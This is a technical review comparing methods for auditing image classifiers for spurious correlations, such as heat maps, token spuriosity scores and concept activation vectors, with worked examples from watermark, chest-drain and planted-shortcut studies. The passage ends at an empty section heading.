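# Finding spurious correlations in vision models: heat maps, clustered explanations and latent-concept analysis compared

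## What an audit for spurious correlations has to find

An image classifier takes a picture and returns a score for each label on a fixed list, such as "cow" or "collapsed lung". Most classifiers today are neural networks that learn from correctly labeled pictures. The labels do not specify which part of a picture should matter, so the network can use any feature that tends to accompany a label in the examples. A correlation between a feature and a label is spurious if it exists for some reason other than what the label means. A shortcut is a spuriously correlated feature that the trained model uses. An audit is a systematic search for shortcuts in a trained model, usually by people who do not know beforehand what they will find.

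Cows are the standard everyday example of a spurious correlation, because most photographs of cows also show grass. *Recognition in Terra Incognita* (Beery, Van Horn and Perona, 2018) showed that recognition software correctly identified cows on alpine pasture but missed or misclassified cows on a beach. Collapsed lung, or pneumothorax, is a medical example. Doctors treat it by inserting a chest drain, a tube that lets the trapped air out, so many X-rays labeled "pneumothorax" show a tube. A model that relies on the tube finds patients who have already been diagnosed.

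Some papers call this "Clever Hans behaviour", after a horse that seemed to count, around 1900, but was in fact watching its questioners' faces. *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2019) applies the name to image classifiers, including ones trained on horse photographs that very often had a copyright watermark.

Whether a correlation is spurious depends on the task, so it can't be calculated from the data alone. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), a survey, formally defines a spurious correlation as one between the label and any feature outside the set that people have designated as relevant, however strong the correlation is. The survey's example is a classifier for land birds and water birds. Water birds live near water, so the link between background and label exists outside the dataset too. It is still spurious if the task is to classify birds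 by their own characteristics, but the background would be the relevant feature if the task were to classify them by habitat. Other spurious correlations come from how people collected the pictures, for instance if only the water bird pictures came from a photographer who signs his work.

### Why test accuracy does not expose a shortcut

Developers usually split their labelled pictures at random into a training set and a test set, so every spurious correlation in the training set also appears in the test set. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the consequence with a small network that learned to tell stars from moons. In the training pictures, stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. A network can classify these pictures by shape, by the number of white pixels (the moons are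 smaller) or by position, and its accuracy on test pictures with the same layout doesn't show which rule it learned. This network had learned position, and its accuracy fell to chance once position no longer matched shape.

The same thing happens with real X-rays. In *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019) examined a chest X-ray network that scored an AUROC of 0.87 on pneumothorax. (AUROC is the probability that a model scores a random positive case higher than a random negative one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.) A radiologist reviewing the model's errors noticed that many of the missed cases had no chest drain. In the test set, 80% of the pneumothorax cases had one. AUROC was 0.94 for cases with a drain and 0.77 for the untreated cases without one, which are the life-threatening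 ones.

Kina and Petersen (2026) set up a sharper contrast in *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation*, training a standard network on X-rays in which 75% of the pneumothorax cases had a drain and most of the other patients had none. AUROC was 0.995 when every sick patient in the test had a drain and no healthy one did. When they reversed the pairing, it fell to 0.226, far worse than guessing. The test set held only 100 images, but its small size is unlikely to explain such a wide gap. Kina and Petersen add that large pre-trained image encoders do not solve the problem, since nothing in the training of a classifier on top of one discourages it from using a feature that predicts the label.

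Both comparisons require labels showing which X-rays contain a drain, and an auditor usually has no such labels. *Bias Leaves a Gradient Trail* (2026) notes that the people who analyse a deployed model often do not know the spurious attribute, and that new annotations can be expensive. This explains the interest in methods that use the model itself to identify the feature.

### Properties that decide which method can find a shortcut

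Known shortcuts vary in kind. For medical images, *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) lists the hospital that took the X-ray, the make of the MRI scanner, surgical ink on the skin and the letters that mark left and right. A method that easily finds one of these may miss another.

Position matters mainly for methods that compare pictures pixel by pixel. A scanner's timestamp sits in the same corner every time, while a ruler beside a mole can lie on any side and at any angle. Pahde, Wiegand and colleagues (2025) point out in *Ensuring Medical AI Safety* that grouping pictures by where the important pixels lie works only if the feature is compact and stays in roughly the same place.

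A shortcut can also be a colour cast, a change in brightness, blur or scanner noise, which affects the whole image and can't be traced to one spot. The network may also represent such features in different layers than it represents objects. Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues (2026), in *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP*, attached small classifiers to successive layers of a medical image network and tracked how confident each one was. They report that confidence rose in late layers for drains and in early layers for scanner differences, which matches earlier experiments with planted artifacts. The evidence is thin, because pneumothorax cases without a drain also showed the late rise and one of the two scanner groups contained only four positive cases. Still, an auditor who inspects only one layer could miss shortcuts represented in others.

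A spurious feature is harder to identify when it overlaps the object. If the important pixels lie on a ruler, they are clearly not on the mole, but if a watermark runs across the object, reliance on the watermark looks much like reliance on the object. ImageNet, the photo collection behind much of this research, has both situations in its carton class. According to *Disentangled Explanations of Neural Network Predictions by Finding Relevant Subspaces* (2022), pictures of cartons often carry a watermark of Chinese characters, generally across the centre, and many also have a domain name or timestamp at the bottom right. Features can also overlap in meaning. Pahde and colleagues give the example of a skin-cancer model whose representation of suspicious colours mixes with natural variation in skin tone.

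Both rare and very common shortcuts are hard to find. A rare shortcut is easy to miss because most pictures do not contain it, so most explanations look fine. A shortcut in nearly every picture of a class is hard to find because many methods look for unusual behaviour, and here the shortcut is the normal behaviour. In the pneumothorax data, for example, the X-rays without a drain were the unusual ones.

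Some signals are invisible to people, such as the fine high-frequency patterns that Geirhos and colleagues mention. A method may isolate the affected pictures, but a person looking at them will not see what they share.

### Neurons, relevance and concepts

A neural network computes its scores in layers, each of which transforms the numbers from the layer before. In a convolutional network, a common design for images, a layer passes many small filters over its input. Each filter produces a grid of numbers, called a channel, that shows where in the picture the filter's pattern occurs. Work on auditing usually treats each channel as one neuron. The neuron's activation is a measure of how strongly it responds to a picture, such as the largest number in its grid. A layer with *m* neurons turns a picture *x* into a list of *m* activations, *a*(*x*), which is a point in an *m*-dimensional space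 called the layer's latent space.

Relevance measures how much a pixel, a neuron or a concept contributed to one particular prediction. A common way to compute it is layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the final score backwards through the network. A heat map shows the relevance of every pixel. A neuron can be highly active but have little relevance, for example if it responds strongly to a watermark but hardly affects the prediction. Dreyer, Berend and colleagues (2025) therefore stress in *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* that finding a concept inside a model does not show how the model uses it. Kina and Petersen's network, for example, had encoded signs of the disease, but the drain outweighed them in the score. When Kina and Petersen adjusted only the final scores, separately for patients with and without a drain, AUROC on the reversed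 test rose from 0.226 to 0.73.

A concept is a feature that people can recognise and that the network represents internally. Some authors use the word more broadly. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review, also counts features that have no natural human description, and says researchers have hardly explored these. In the simplest case, one neuron represents one concept. To identify that concept, an auditor takes the neuron's reference images, the pictures in the dataset to which it responds most, and looks for what they have in common.

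A neuron often responds to more than one concept, in which case it is called polysemantic. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) describes a neuron that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs, and *PURE* (2024) describes one that responds to hairy dogs and to mazes. The usual explanation is that a network has more features to represent than it has neurons, so it spreads features over several neurons and each neuron serves several features. In an audit, a neuron's top reference images may therefore all show dogs even though it also responds to watermarks. Several neurons can also represent the same concept.

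For these reasons many researchers look for concepts in directions of the latent space, meaning weighted combinations of neurons. The best-known tool is the concept activation vector, or CAV, from Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*. The auditor collects pictures with the concept and pictures without it, runs both sets through the network, and trains a linear classifier to separate their activations in some layer. That classifier computes

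*w* · *a*(*x*) + *b*,

where *w* contains one weight per neuron and *b* is a constant, and assigns a picture to the concept if the result is positive. The weight vector *w* is the CAV. It stands at right angles to the boundary between the two sets and points towards the side with the concept, so *w* · *a*(*x*) ranks any new picture by how much of the concept the layer registers in it.

A concept activation vector (CAV) can be trained on few pictures (Kim and colleagues used 30 per concept in some experiments), but training always returns a vector, even for random pictures. Kim and colleagues therefore retrain the CAV many times, typically 500, against different random pictures and discard concepts whose influence on the class is not consistent. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, add that the concept pictures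 and the comparison pictures should normally come from the same class, or the vector will pick up the object along with the artifact. More important for auditing, training a CAV requires examples of the concept, so it is a way to follow up a suspicion. Directions that need no examples, such as the principal components of the activations, avoid this requirement, but a person has to work out what each direction means.

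### From a candidate to a shortcut

Auditors can use explanations in several ways. They can read heat maps one picture at a time, or cluster the heat maps of a whole dataset and look at a few pictures from each cluster. They can compute the relevance of concepts instead of pixels, for one prediction or for the typical predictions of a class. They can also study the concepts directly rather than through single predictions, either by going through the most important neurons or principal directions of each class, or by mapping all the neurons of a layer at once and looking for ones that do not belong. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* also describes detection methods that do not use explanations, such as systematically altering the input. These tend to require prior knowledge of what to alter, or an assumption such as that shortcuts are easier to learn than the real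 features.

All of these approaches yield only candidates. Pahde and colleagues stress that unusual behaviour may be clinically valid but rare, so a domain expert has to judge whether the feature is legitimate. A test then has to show that the model depends on it. One test is to add the feature to pictures that lack it and see whether the predictions change. *SwordBench* (2026) does this by overlaying watermark text on ImageNet pictures and keeping the pairs of class and text for which accuracy drops substantially. Both steps are needed because a watermark is harmless if the model ignores it, and a feature on which the model depends heavily may be the right one to use.

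This report compares the methods on thoroughness, effort and scalability. Thoroughness is what share of a model's shortcuts a method finds, and which kinds. It is the hardest to measure because nobody has a complete list of the shortcuts in a real model, which is one reason researchers plant artificial ones. Effort is the computing and human time that an audit takes, including time spent on false alarms. Scalability is how that effort grows with the number of images, classes and neurons. Dreyer and colleagues regard dependence on manual inspection as the main obstacle to scaling earlier methods to large models and datasets.

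### A running example

Suppose that a class has 1,300 training pictures, that 13 of them (1%) carry the same watermark across the centre, and that no other class has the watermark. Suppose also that the model has learned to raise the score of this class whenever the watermark appears. The 1% is an assumption, but the class size and the watermark are realistic. *SwordBench* uses 1,170 training and 130 validation pictures for each ImageNet class that it samples. *Mark My Words* (2023) found that Chinese watermarks affect a significant number of ImageNet classes besides the known case of cartons, and that all the networks it studied were sensitive to them.

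In that case, every picture with the watermark belongs to the class, but only 1% of the class's pictures have it. Even if the model recognised all 13 of those by the watermark alone, removing the watermark would lower its accuracy on the class's training pictures by just one percentage point. ImageNet's official validation set has 50 pictures per class, so at a rate of 1% there is a 60% chance that none of them has a watermark. The more serious errors would come after deployment, when the model is given a watermarked picture of something else.

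At one minute per picture, a person would need just under 22 hours to look at every training picture in this class. ImageNet has 1,000 classes, and looking through 1,000 classes of this size would take about 21,700 hours.

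## Heat maps of single predictions

If a classifier labels a picture "horse" and the heat map shows most of the relevance on a watermark in the corner, the auditor has found a possible shortcut. Making a heat map does not require a list of suspected features, so it is an obvious place to start an audit. Several methods can compute one, and they can produce different maps for the same prediction.

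### Layer-wise relevance propagation

Bach, Binder and colleagues introduced layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (2015). LRP divides a class's score among the pixels of the image. According to the survey *White Box Methods for Explanations of Convolutional Neural Networks in Image Classification* (2021), it starts from the score before the softmax, the network's last step, which turns the scores of all classes into probabilities. LRP takes this score as the relevance of the output neuron and works backwards one layer at a time. It distributes each neuron's relevance among the neurons that feed it, in proportion to how much each contributed to its input.

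Suppose neuron *i* has activation *a*ᵢ and feeds neuron *j* in the next layer through a connection with weight *w*ᵢⱼ. Its contribution to *j* is *z*ᵢⱼ = *a*ᵢ*w*ᵢⱼ, and its relevance is

*R*ᵢ = Σⱼ (*z*ᵢⱼ / Σₖ *z*ₖⱼ) *R*ⱼ,

where the sum over *k* covers all the neurons that feed *j*. The fractions for each *j* add up to 1, so the total relevance is the same in every layer, and the relevances of the pixels add up to the score.

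An example network has three input pixels, two neurons (A and B) and a score for "horse". The watermark pixel has the value 2, and the horse and grass pixels each have the value 1.

- A receives the watermark pixel with weight 2 and the horse pixel with weight 1, so its activation is 4 + 1 = 5.
- B receives the horse pixel with weight 4 and the grass pixel with weight −1, so its activation is 4 − 1 = 3.
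- The score is 2 × A + 1 × B = 10 + 3 = 13.

LRP starts with the score of 13. A contributed 10 of it and B contributed 3, so these are their relevances. Four fifths of A's input came from the watermark, so the watermark gets 8 of A's 10 and the horse gets 2. B's input of 3 was made up of 4 from the horse and −1 from the grass, so they get 4 and −1. In total, the watermark has a relevance of 8, the horse 6 and the grass −1, which adds up to 13. Relevance is evidence for the class if it is positive and against it if it is negative. If the weight between A and the score were 0, A would still respond to the watermark just as strongly, but the watermark's relevance would be 0.

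In real networks the total relevance is only roughly constant. According to *Explaining and Interpreting LSTMs* (2019), some relevance goes to the neurons' biases (constants that they add to their input) and some to a stabilising term, which prevents division by numbers close to zero.

Conserving the total does not guarantee a meaningful map. Bach and colleagues define LRP as a set of constraints that many formulas satisfy, and give an example of a formula that conserves relevance perfectly but assigns every pixel the same sign. Sensible formulas can also produce different maps. A common variant counts only positive contributions, and in the example above it would give 8 to the watermark, 5 to the horse and 0 to the grass. An auditor comparing maps should therefore use the same formula for all of them.

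To draw the map, the software adds up the relevances of each pixel's red, green and blue values, scales the sums to between −1 and 1, and colours the pixels accordingly. *Resolving challenges in deep learning-based analyses of histopathological images using explanation methods* uses red for pixels that favour the class and blue for pixels that contradict it. If the software scales each map to its own maximum, the same shade of red can stand for different amounts of relevance in two maps.

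### Gradients, Grad-CAM and occlusion

The gradient of the score measures how much the score would change if a pixel changed slightly. Occlusion covers part of the picture and measures how far the score drops. For the small network above, the three methods give these results:

| Pixel | Value | LRP relevance | Gradient | Drop in score if the pixel is 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Watermark | 2 | 8 | 4 | 8 |
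| Horse | 1 | 6 | 6 | 5 |
| Grass | 1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |

The gradient is larger for the horse than for the watermark, although the watermark contributed more to the score. A gradient map can therefore direct an auditor away from a shortcut. (The drop for the horse is 5 because B, like most neurons in image classifiers, outputs 0 when its input is negative.)

*Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) compared LRP with gradients on networks that had learned to dig a tunnel through the wall of bricks in the video game Breakout. The relevance LRP assigned to the tunnel rose as the networks developed this strategy during training, while the gradient maps showed nothing there.

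*Grad-CAM* (2016) uses gradients at the last convolutional layer instead of at the pixels. It weights each channel by how strongly the class score depends on it, then adds the channels up. The resulting map is coarse. In the widely used ResNet-50, the last convolutional layer has a 7 × 7 grid for a 224 × 224-pixel picture, so each cell covers 32 × 32 pixels. That resolution is enough to separate a horse from the sky, but a small timestamp may blend into whatever is next to it.

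Occlusion is easy to understand but slow, because the network has to process the picture again for every covered patch. Covering a patch also creates a picture unlike any in the training data, and the network may respond to the cover itself, a problem known as missingness bias. *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers* (Kang, Anzaku and colleagues, 2026) gives examples in which masking parts of a picture changed ResNet-50's prediction from "corgi" to "doormat" and from "brambling" (a bird) to "crossword puzzle".

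### The shortcuts that heat maps show well

To audit a class, a person computes heat maps for some of its pictures and looks for relevance in places that should not matter. A place or object that appears repeatedly becomes a candidate to test.

*Analyzing Classifiers* (Bach, Montavon and colleagues, 2015) is the best-known success. It compared a neural network with a Fisher vector classifier, an older kind of model based on statistics of small image patches, on PASCAL VOC 2007, a collection of about 10,000 photographs with 20 classes of object. The two models were almost equally good at finding horses. Average precision, which measures how well a model ranks pictures with the object above the rest, was 81.6% for the network and 80.5% for the Fisher vector model. The network's heat maps showed relevance on the horse, while the Fisher vector model's showed almost all of it in the bottom left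 corner, where the researchers found a copyright tag.

Lapuschkin and colleagues later reported that about a fifth of the horse pictures had such a tag. Cutting it out stopped the Fisher vector model from detecting the horse, and pasting it onto a picture of a sports car made the model classify the picture as a horse. The dataset had been a standard benchmark for years, and apparently nobody had noticed the tags. The same model recognised boats mainly by the water below them, and it classified a shipwreck on land as an aeroplane.

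The other famous early case, a classifier that recognises wolves by the snow behind them, was given this flaw on purpose. *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016) trained it on 20 pictures, chosen so that every wolf had snow in the background and no husky did, to find out whether explanations would help people see the problem.

The tag, the water and the snow are easy to see in a heat map because they are visible and lie mostly outside the animal or boat. The tag was also common and nearly always in the same area, so it stood out even when the heat maps of many horse pictures were averaged. Averaging would not help find a rare watermark. If 1% of the pictures have one, averaging shrinks its relevance to a hundredth, and also spreads it out if its position varies.

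### How many maps an auditor has to read

Delzer and Bender point out that when a model relies on a spurious feature, its heat map for an image without that feature can still look valid.

If a fraction *p* of a class contains the shortcut, the chance of meeting it at least once in *n* randomly chosen maps is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

A reader needs 14 maps for a 95% chance of seeing the shortcut at least once if it is in 20% of the pictures, as with the horse tags. The number rises to 19 maps if the shortcut is in 15% of the pictures, 299 at 1% and 2,995 at 0.1%. It is roughly 3/*p* when *p*, the share of pictures with the shortcut, is small, so a shortcut that is ten times rarer requires about ten times as many maps.

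By the same calculation, an auditor who reads 50 random maps and finds nothing suspicious can rule out, with 95% confidence, only shortcuts that occur in more than about 6% of the class's images. Even this assumes that the auditor would recognise the shortcut on sight.

In the running example, 13 of 1,300 pictures have the watermark. Because the class is small and the auditor does not draw the same picture twice, 267 maps are enough for a 95% chance of seeing at least one watermark. At one minute per map, that takes about four and a half hours. For 1,000 such classes it would take about 4,450 hours, which is a fifth of the time needed to look at every picture but more than two years of full-time work. Computing the maps takes much less time, since LRP needs only one forward and one backward pass through the network per picture. Lapuschkin and colleagues say that having experts read individual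 maps is laborious and costly, and that it "does not scale well".

An auditor may also see a shortcut once without noticing it. In a large class where 1% of pictures have a watermark, a sample of 299 maps includes an average of three from watermarked pictures, and many of the others show some stray relevance on the background. An auditor who needs to see the same oddity three times before suspecting a pattern would have to read 628 maps for a 95% chance of seeing it that often.

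People reading heat maps can miss even frequent shortcuts. The neural network in the horse comparison accepted only square pictures, so the researchers filled the empty margins by repeating the border pixels. In aeroplane pictures, these margins were mostly plain blue, and the network learned to use them as evidence of an aeroplane. Few photographs are square, so the researchers had probably seen many affected pictures. But they missed the problem when they checked heat maps for all 20 classes by hand, and Lapuschkin and colleagues found it only when they clustered the maps. Sampling more pictures would probably not have helped, because the difficulty was in recognising that a plain strip of sky-coloured pixels was suspicious.

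### Where the evidence is, but not what it is

A heat map shows where the evidence for a prediction is in the image, but not which property of that region the model used. If the map highlights a mole, the model could be using the mole's shape, texture or colour, or the lighting of the photograph, and the map could look much the same in each case.

The heat map doesn't show which colour mattered, partly because it adds up the relevances of the red, green and blue values to give one number per pixel. This makes the map readable, and *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned* (2015) counts it as an advantage of LRP.

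A colour cast or a change in brightness affects all 50,176 pixels of a 224 × 224 picture. If the network's score depends on it, the heat map may spread relevance so thinly that no area stands out, or concentrate it around edges and textures that the network's filters respond to anyway. Blur is similar, because it changes how every edge looks and isn't confined to one area. Delzer and Bender say that heat maps make it hard to judge the importance of overlapping concepts, especially when several of them are non-local, such as background texture and colour cast.

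In one of their experiments, they trained a classifier to recognise smiling people in photographs that all had a watermark in the bottom right corner. The watermark was usually bolder if the person was smiling. The heat maps clearly showed relevance on the watermark, and in some of them the mouth had almost none. But every picture had a watermark, so its presence could not be the clue. To find out that the clue was its boldness, an auditor who had located the watermark would still have to compare pictures of both classes and notice that a bold one counted in favour of "smiling" and against "not smiling".

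The watermark in the running example is even harder to detect, because it crosses the centre of the picture, where the object usually is. A very sharp map might show the outlines of the letters, but a coarse Grad-CAM map would probably show only a warm patch in the middle. A later section describes separate heat maps for individual concepts, which are meant to solve this problem.

### Scoring the maps automatically

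If a dataset contains bounding boxes, rectangles that people have drawn around the objects, software can check whether the relevance is inside them. *Analyzing Classifiers* did this in 2015 by dividing the average relevance outside the box by the average relevance inside it. Kang and colleagues developed a similar measure for vision transformers, networks that cut a picture into square patches and process each one as a token. Their model, ViT-B/16, turns a picture of 224 × 224 pixels into 196 tokens.

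A vision transformer can process a picture with some tokens missing, so there is no need to cover a patch with grey or black. Kang and colleagues remove one token at a time and record how much the model's confidence in the correct class falls. This fall is the token's influence. They then calculate two scores for each picture:

- The Average Token Spuriosity Index (A-TSI) is the average influence of the tokens outside the box divided by the average influence of those inside.
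- The Maximum Token Spuriosity Index (M-TSI) is the largest influence of any token outside the box divided by the largest influence of any token inside.

If removing the most influential token outside the box lowers confidence by 0.06, and removing the most influential one inside lowers it by 0.03, the M-TSI is 2. Scores above 1 mean the model relied more on the surroundings than on the object.

Kang and colleagues applied this to the ImageNet validation set of about 50,000 pictures. They left out 11,221 pictures in which the box covered more than 160 of the 196 tokens. They compared three models with the same architecture but different training. One learned from labels in the usual way (supervised training). The other two used self-supervised methods, which learn from pictures without labels: DINO, in which one copy of a network learns to match the output of another, and MAE, in which a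 network learns to reconstruct missing parts of pictures. The average scores were as follows:

| Training | M-TSI, all three models correct (26,317 pictures) | M-TSI, at least one model wrong (12,458 pictures) | A-TSI, all correct | A-TSI, at least one wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised | 0.64 | 0.94 | 0.54 | 0.51 |
| DINO | 0.35 | 0.83 | 0.33 | 0.44 |
| MAE | 0.68 | 0.84 | 0.61 | 0.49 |

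On the pictures that all three models classified correctly, DINO relied much less on the surroundings than the other two. The findings from an audit of one model may therefore not apply to another, even if both have the same architecture and classify the same pictures correctly.

Kang and colleagues also conclude that misclassified pictures involve more spurious features, but their results only partly support this. A-TSI was lower for misclassified pictures in two of the three models. M-TSI was higher on average, but for the supervised and MAE models this held only for pictures whose box covered at most 80 tokens, and the difference was reversed for larger objects.

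Object size also affects M-TSI in another way. If a box covers 5 tokens, the score compares the largest influence among the 191 tokens outside it with the largest among the 5 inside. Even if influence were distributed at random, the larger group would usually contain the highest value. Kang and colleagues regard the high scores for small objects as a sign that M-TSI detects spurious correlations better there, but this imbalance may explain some of the effect. For every model, space bar, puck and ping-pong ball, all tiny objects, were the three classes with the highest M-TSI among correctly classified pictures.

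The researchers looked at several hundred pictures to find out what caused high scores. In some, the model relied on watermarks, and in many sports pictures it relied on the players. Other high scores had less to do with shortcuts. In the rapeseed class, some boxes surrounded a few plants and others the whole field. The box for a space bar excludes the rest of the keyboard, although a person would also use the keyboard to recognise it. An auditor has to sort out such false alarms by eye.

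There is no ground truth for measuring how many real shortcuts the scores find or miss. As a partial check, Kang and colleagues added noise either to the object or to its surroundings in 4,375 pictures and compared the effects. Depending on the model and the score, the noise test and the token scores gave the same answer about which of the two mattered more in 60% to 80% of pictures. They also calculated the indices from Grad-CAM maps instead of token removal. For A-TSI, the two versions were almost uncorrelated, so two reasonable kinds of heat map can lead to largely different sets of suspicious pictures.

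Kang and colleagues trained the three models to classify breast masses in VinDr-Mammo, a collection of mammograms, using the breast area in place of the bounding box. The influential tokens lay on breast tissue in images with low scores, but in some images with high scores they lay outside the breast, for instance on fatty tissue of the chest. This is a plausible warning sign, but these are individual examples and do not establish what the models had picked up from the chest or how often they used it.

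### How much reading the scores save

The main benefit is that an auditor can read the most suspicious maps first instead of drawing them at random. Suppose the watermark in the running example were in a corner, away from the object, and strongly influenced the predictions. The 13 affected pictures would tend to rank near the top of all 1,300, and the auditor might find several within the first few dozen maps.

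The list has to rank individual pictures, because class averages hide rare shortcuts. If the typical M-TSI in the class were 0.64 and the 13 watermarked pictures scored 5, the class average would rise only to 0.68, far below the averages of 3 or more for pucks and ping-pong balls. Ranking the pictures takes more computation than LRP, because the model has to process each one 197 times, once whole and once without each token, or about 256,000 runs for the class. Someone also has to draw the boxes if the dataset doesn't include them.

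The ranking would probably fail if the watermark were across the centre, as in the original example. The influential tokens would be inside the box, so the pictures would get low scores and move towards the bottom of the list. The ranking would probably also miss colour casts, because removing one token leaves the same cast in the other 195 and hardly changes the confidence.

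## Whether explanations reveal a shortcut nobody suspects

An auditor who suspects that a model relies on a hospital's tag can check whether its heat maps show relevance on the tag, but an auditor without that suspicion has to notice from the explanations alone that something is wrong. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested whether this is possible in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*. They planted shortcuts in models and examined heat maps, concept scores, and rankings of the training pictures that most influenced a prediction. None of the three reliably exposed a shortcut that the user did not already know about.

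### Planting a tag, stripes or blur

The experiments used hand X-rays sorted into five age groups (12,282 training pictures), knee X-rays graded for arthritis (5,778 training pictures) and photographs of ten dog breeds. Adebayo and colleagues added a signal to the pictures of one class, which they call the aligned class. The signal was a hospital tag with the letters "MGH", a pattern of vertical stripes or a blurred background. For example, they put the tag on the hand X-rays of children before puberty.

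A model may ignore a planted signal, so they also measured how much each model relied on it. They took pictures that lacked the signal and that the model did not assign to the class aligned with it, then added the signal. The spurious score is the share of these pictures that the model then assigned to the aligned class. They counted a model as spurious if it scored above 0.85 for one of the signals, and as normal if it scored below 0.1 for every signal and class.

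These thresholds exclude models that rely only partly on a shortcut. A model that changed its prediction on 40% of the pictures would make serious errors in use, but it counted as neither spurious nor normal. The results therefore apply to very strong shortcuts, which should be the easiest to find.

### The heat maps

Adebayo and colleagues tested four kinds of heat map, all based on gradients. Besides the plain gradient, they used SmoothGrad, which averages the gradients of many noisy copies of a picture, and Integrated Gradients, which adds up gradients as the picture changes from black to its real values. The fourth, Guided Backpropagation, discards negative values as it passes gradients back through the network. They did not test LRP.

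To compare two maps, they used the structural similarity index, which is 1 for identical pictures. By their rule of thumb, 0.2 to 0.4 is weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 is moderate and anything above 0.75 is high. They calculated three measures:

- **Known-signal detection** compares the spurious model's map of a picture containing the signal with an ideal map that marks only the signal. A high value is good.
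- **Cause for concern** compares the spurious model's map of a picture without the signal with the normal model's map of the same picture. A high value means that an auditor who sees only such pictures gets no warning.
- **False alarm** compares the two models' maps of the same picture with the signal. A high value means that a map can suggest reliance on the signal when there is none. A variant compares the normal model's map with the ideal map directly.

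The results for bone age were as follows:

| Heat map | Known signal, tag | Normal model against ideal map, tag | Cause for concern, tag | Known signal, blur |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.37 | 0.21 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.39 | 0.20 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.35 | 0.19 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.75 | 0.13 |

The maps marked the tag fairly well when the model relied on it, but they also often marked it when the model didn't. In the dog data, the normal model's gradient maps matched the ideal map slightly better (0.76) than the spurious model's did (0.71). A highlighted tag is therefore only weak evidence that the model uses it.

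Other experiments found similar false alarms. *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?* (2021) used pictures made of two blocks, one with a handwritten digit that determined the class and one with a square that carried no information. Gradients and five other kinds of heat map highlighted both blocks, except in networks trained to resist small adversarial changes to the input. LRP may have the same weakness. *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation* (2022) reports that LRP and Grad-CAM maps occasionally put disproportionate relevance on a black border around the picture, even for a model that had not been trained to use it.

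One possible reason is that heat maps partly trace edges, and a tag has sharp edges. In *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) planted shortcuts in an ImageNet network, such as a small smiley-face patch that made it predict "bullfrog" for almost any picture. They then tested 16 heat-map methods on pictures that contained a patch. Most of the methods struggled to locate the patch better than a simple edge detector, which doesn't use the network at all.

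For blur, the maps bore little resemblance to the ideal map even though the researchers knew what to look for. (The appendix also gives much higher values, from 0.49 to 0.92, for what appears to be the same comparison, so this result is less certain than the one for the tag.)

The cause-for-concern values are harder to interpret, and alone they can't settle whether the maps reveal the shortcut. Adebayo and colleagues take them as evidence that the maps give no warning of an unknown tag. But three of the four methods scored between 0.35 and 0.39, which is weak similarity by the paper's own rule of thumb, so the two models' maps of the same untagged hand differed considerably. An auditor might still not notice a problem, because auditors usually have no normal model for comparison. Two normal models trained from different random starting weights might also produce maps that differ this much,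 and the published tables do not include that comparison.

Guided Backpropagation was the exception, with a similarity of 0.75, but this probably reflects the method more than the models. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018) found that replacing a network's trained weights with random ones did not change the method's maps.

### Concepts that the auditor has to name

The concept scores came from TCAV (testing with concept activation vectors), the method for which Kim and colleagues developed the CAV. For a picture *x*, TCAV calculates how the score of class *k* would change if the layer's activations *a*(*x*) moved slightly in the direction of the concept:

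*S*(*x*) = ∇*h*ₖ(*a*(*x*)) · *w*,

where *h*ₖ is the part of the network that turns activations into the score for class *k*, ∇*h*ₖ is its gradient, and *w* is the CAV, scaled to length 1. The TCAV score is the share of the class's pictures for which *S*(*x*) is positive. If the concept has no consistent influence, it should be around 0.5.

In the small network from the previous section, the "horse" score was 2 × A + 1 × B, so its gradient is (2, 1). If the CAV for the watermark points along neuron A, it is (1, 0), and *S*(*x*) is 2 for every picture, which gives a TCAV score of 1. The TCAV score would also be 1 if the weight of A were 0.002, because TCAV counts only the sign of *S*(*x*). A high TCAV score shows that a concept consistently raises the class score, but not by how much.

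TCAV has an advantage for rare shortcuts, because the pictures it scores don't have to contain the concept. In the running example, it would estimate for all 1,300 pictures whether more of the watermark would raise the class score, so it would matter much less that only 13 contain it. But, as with any CAV, the auditor would have to suspect the watermark first.

Adebayo and colleagues showed this limitation on the bone-age models. Their ordinary concepts were six parts of the hand that radiologists inspect, such as the wrist and the finger joints, each defined by 325 pictures. When they added the tag or the stripes as a concept, TCAV detected the spurious model's reliance on it, with fewer false alarms than the heat maps. When they used only the six parts of the hand, a statistical test could not distinguish the spurious model's scores from the normal model's. TCAV tests each concept separately,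 so the score for the wrist has no obvious reason to change when a model relies on a tag. Blur was difficult to detect even when they included it as a concept.

Rankings of influential training pictures had a similar limitation. If the auditor chose a test picture with the tag, more tagged pictures appeared near the top of the ranking, but choosing such a picture requires already suspecting the tag. The rankings could also be falsely reassuring, because the spurious models did better than the normal one on a common quality check, which tests whether the top training pictures belong to the same class as the test picture.

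### What people concluded from the explanations

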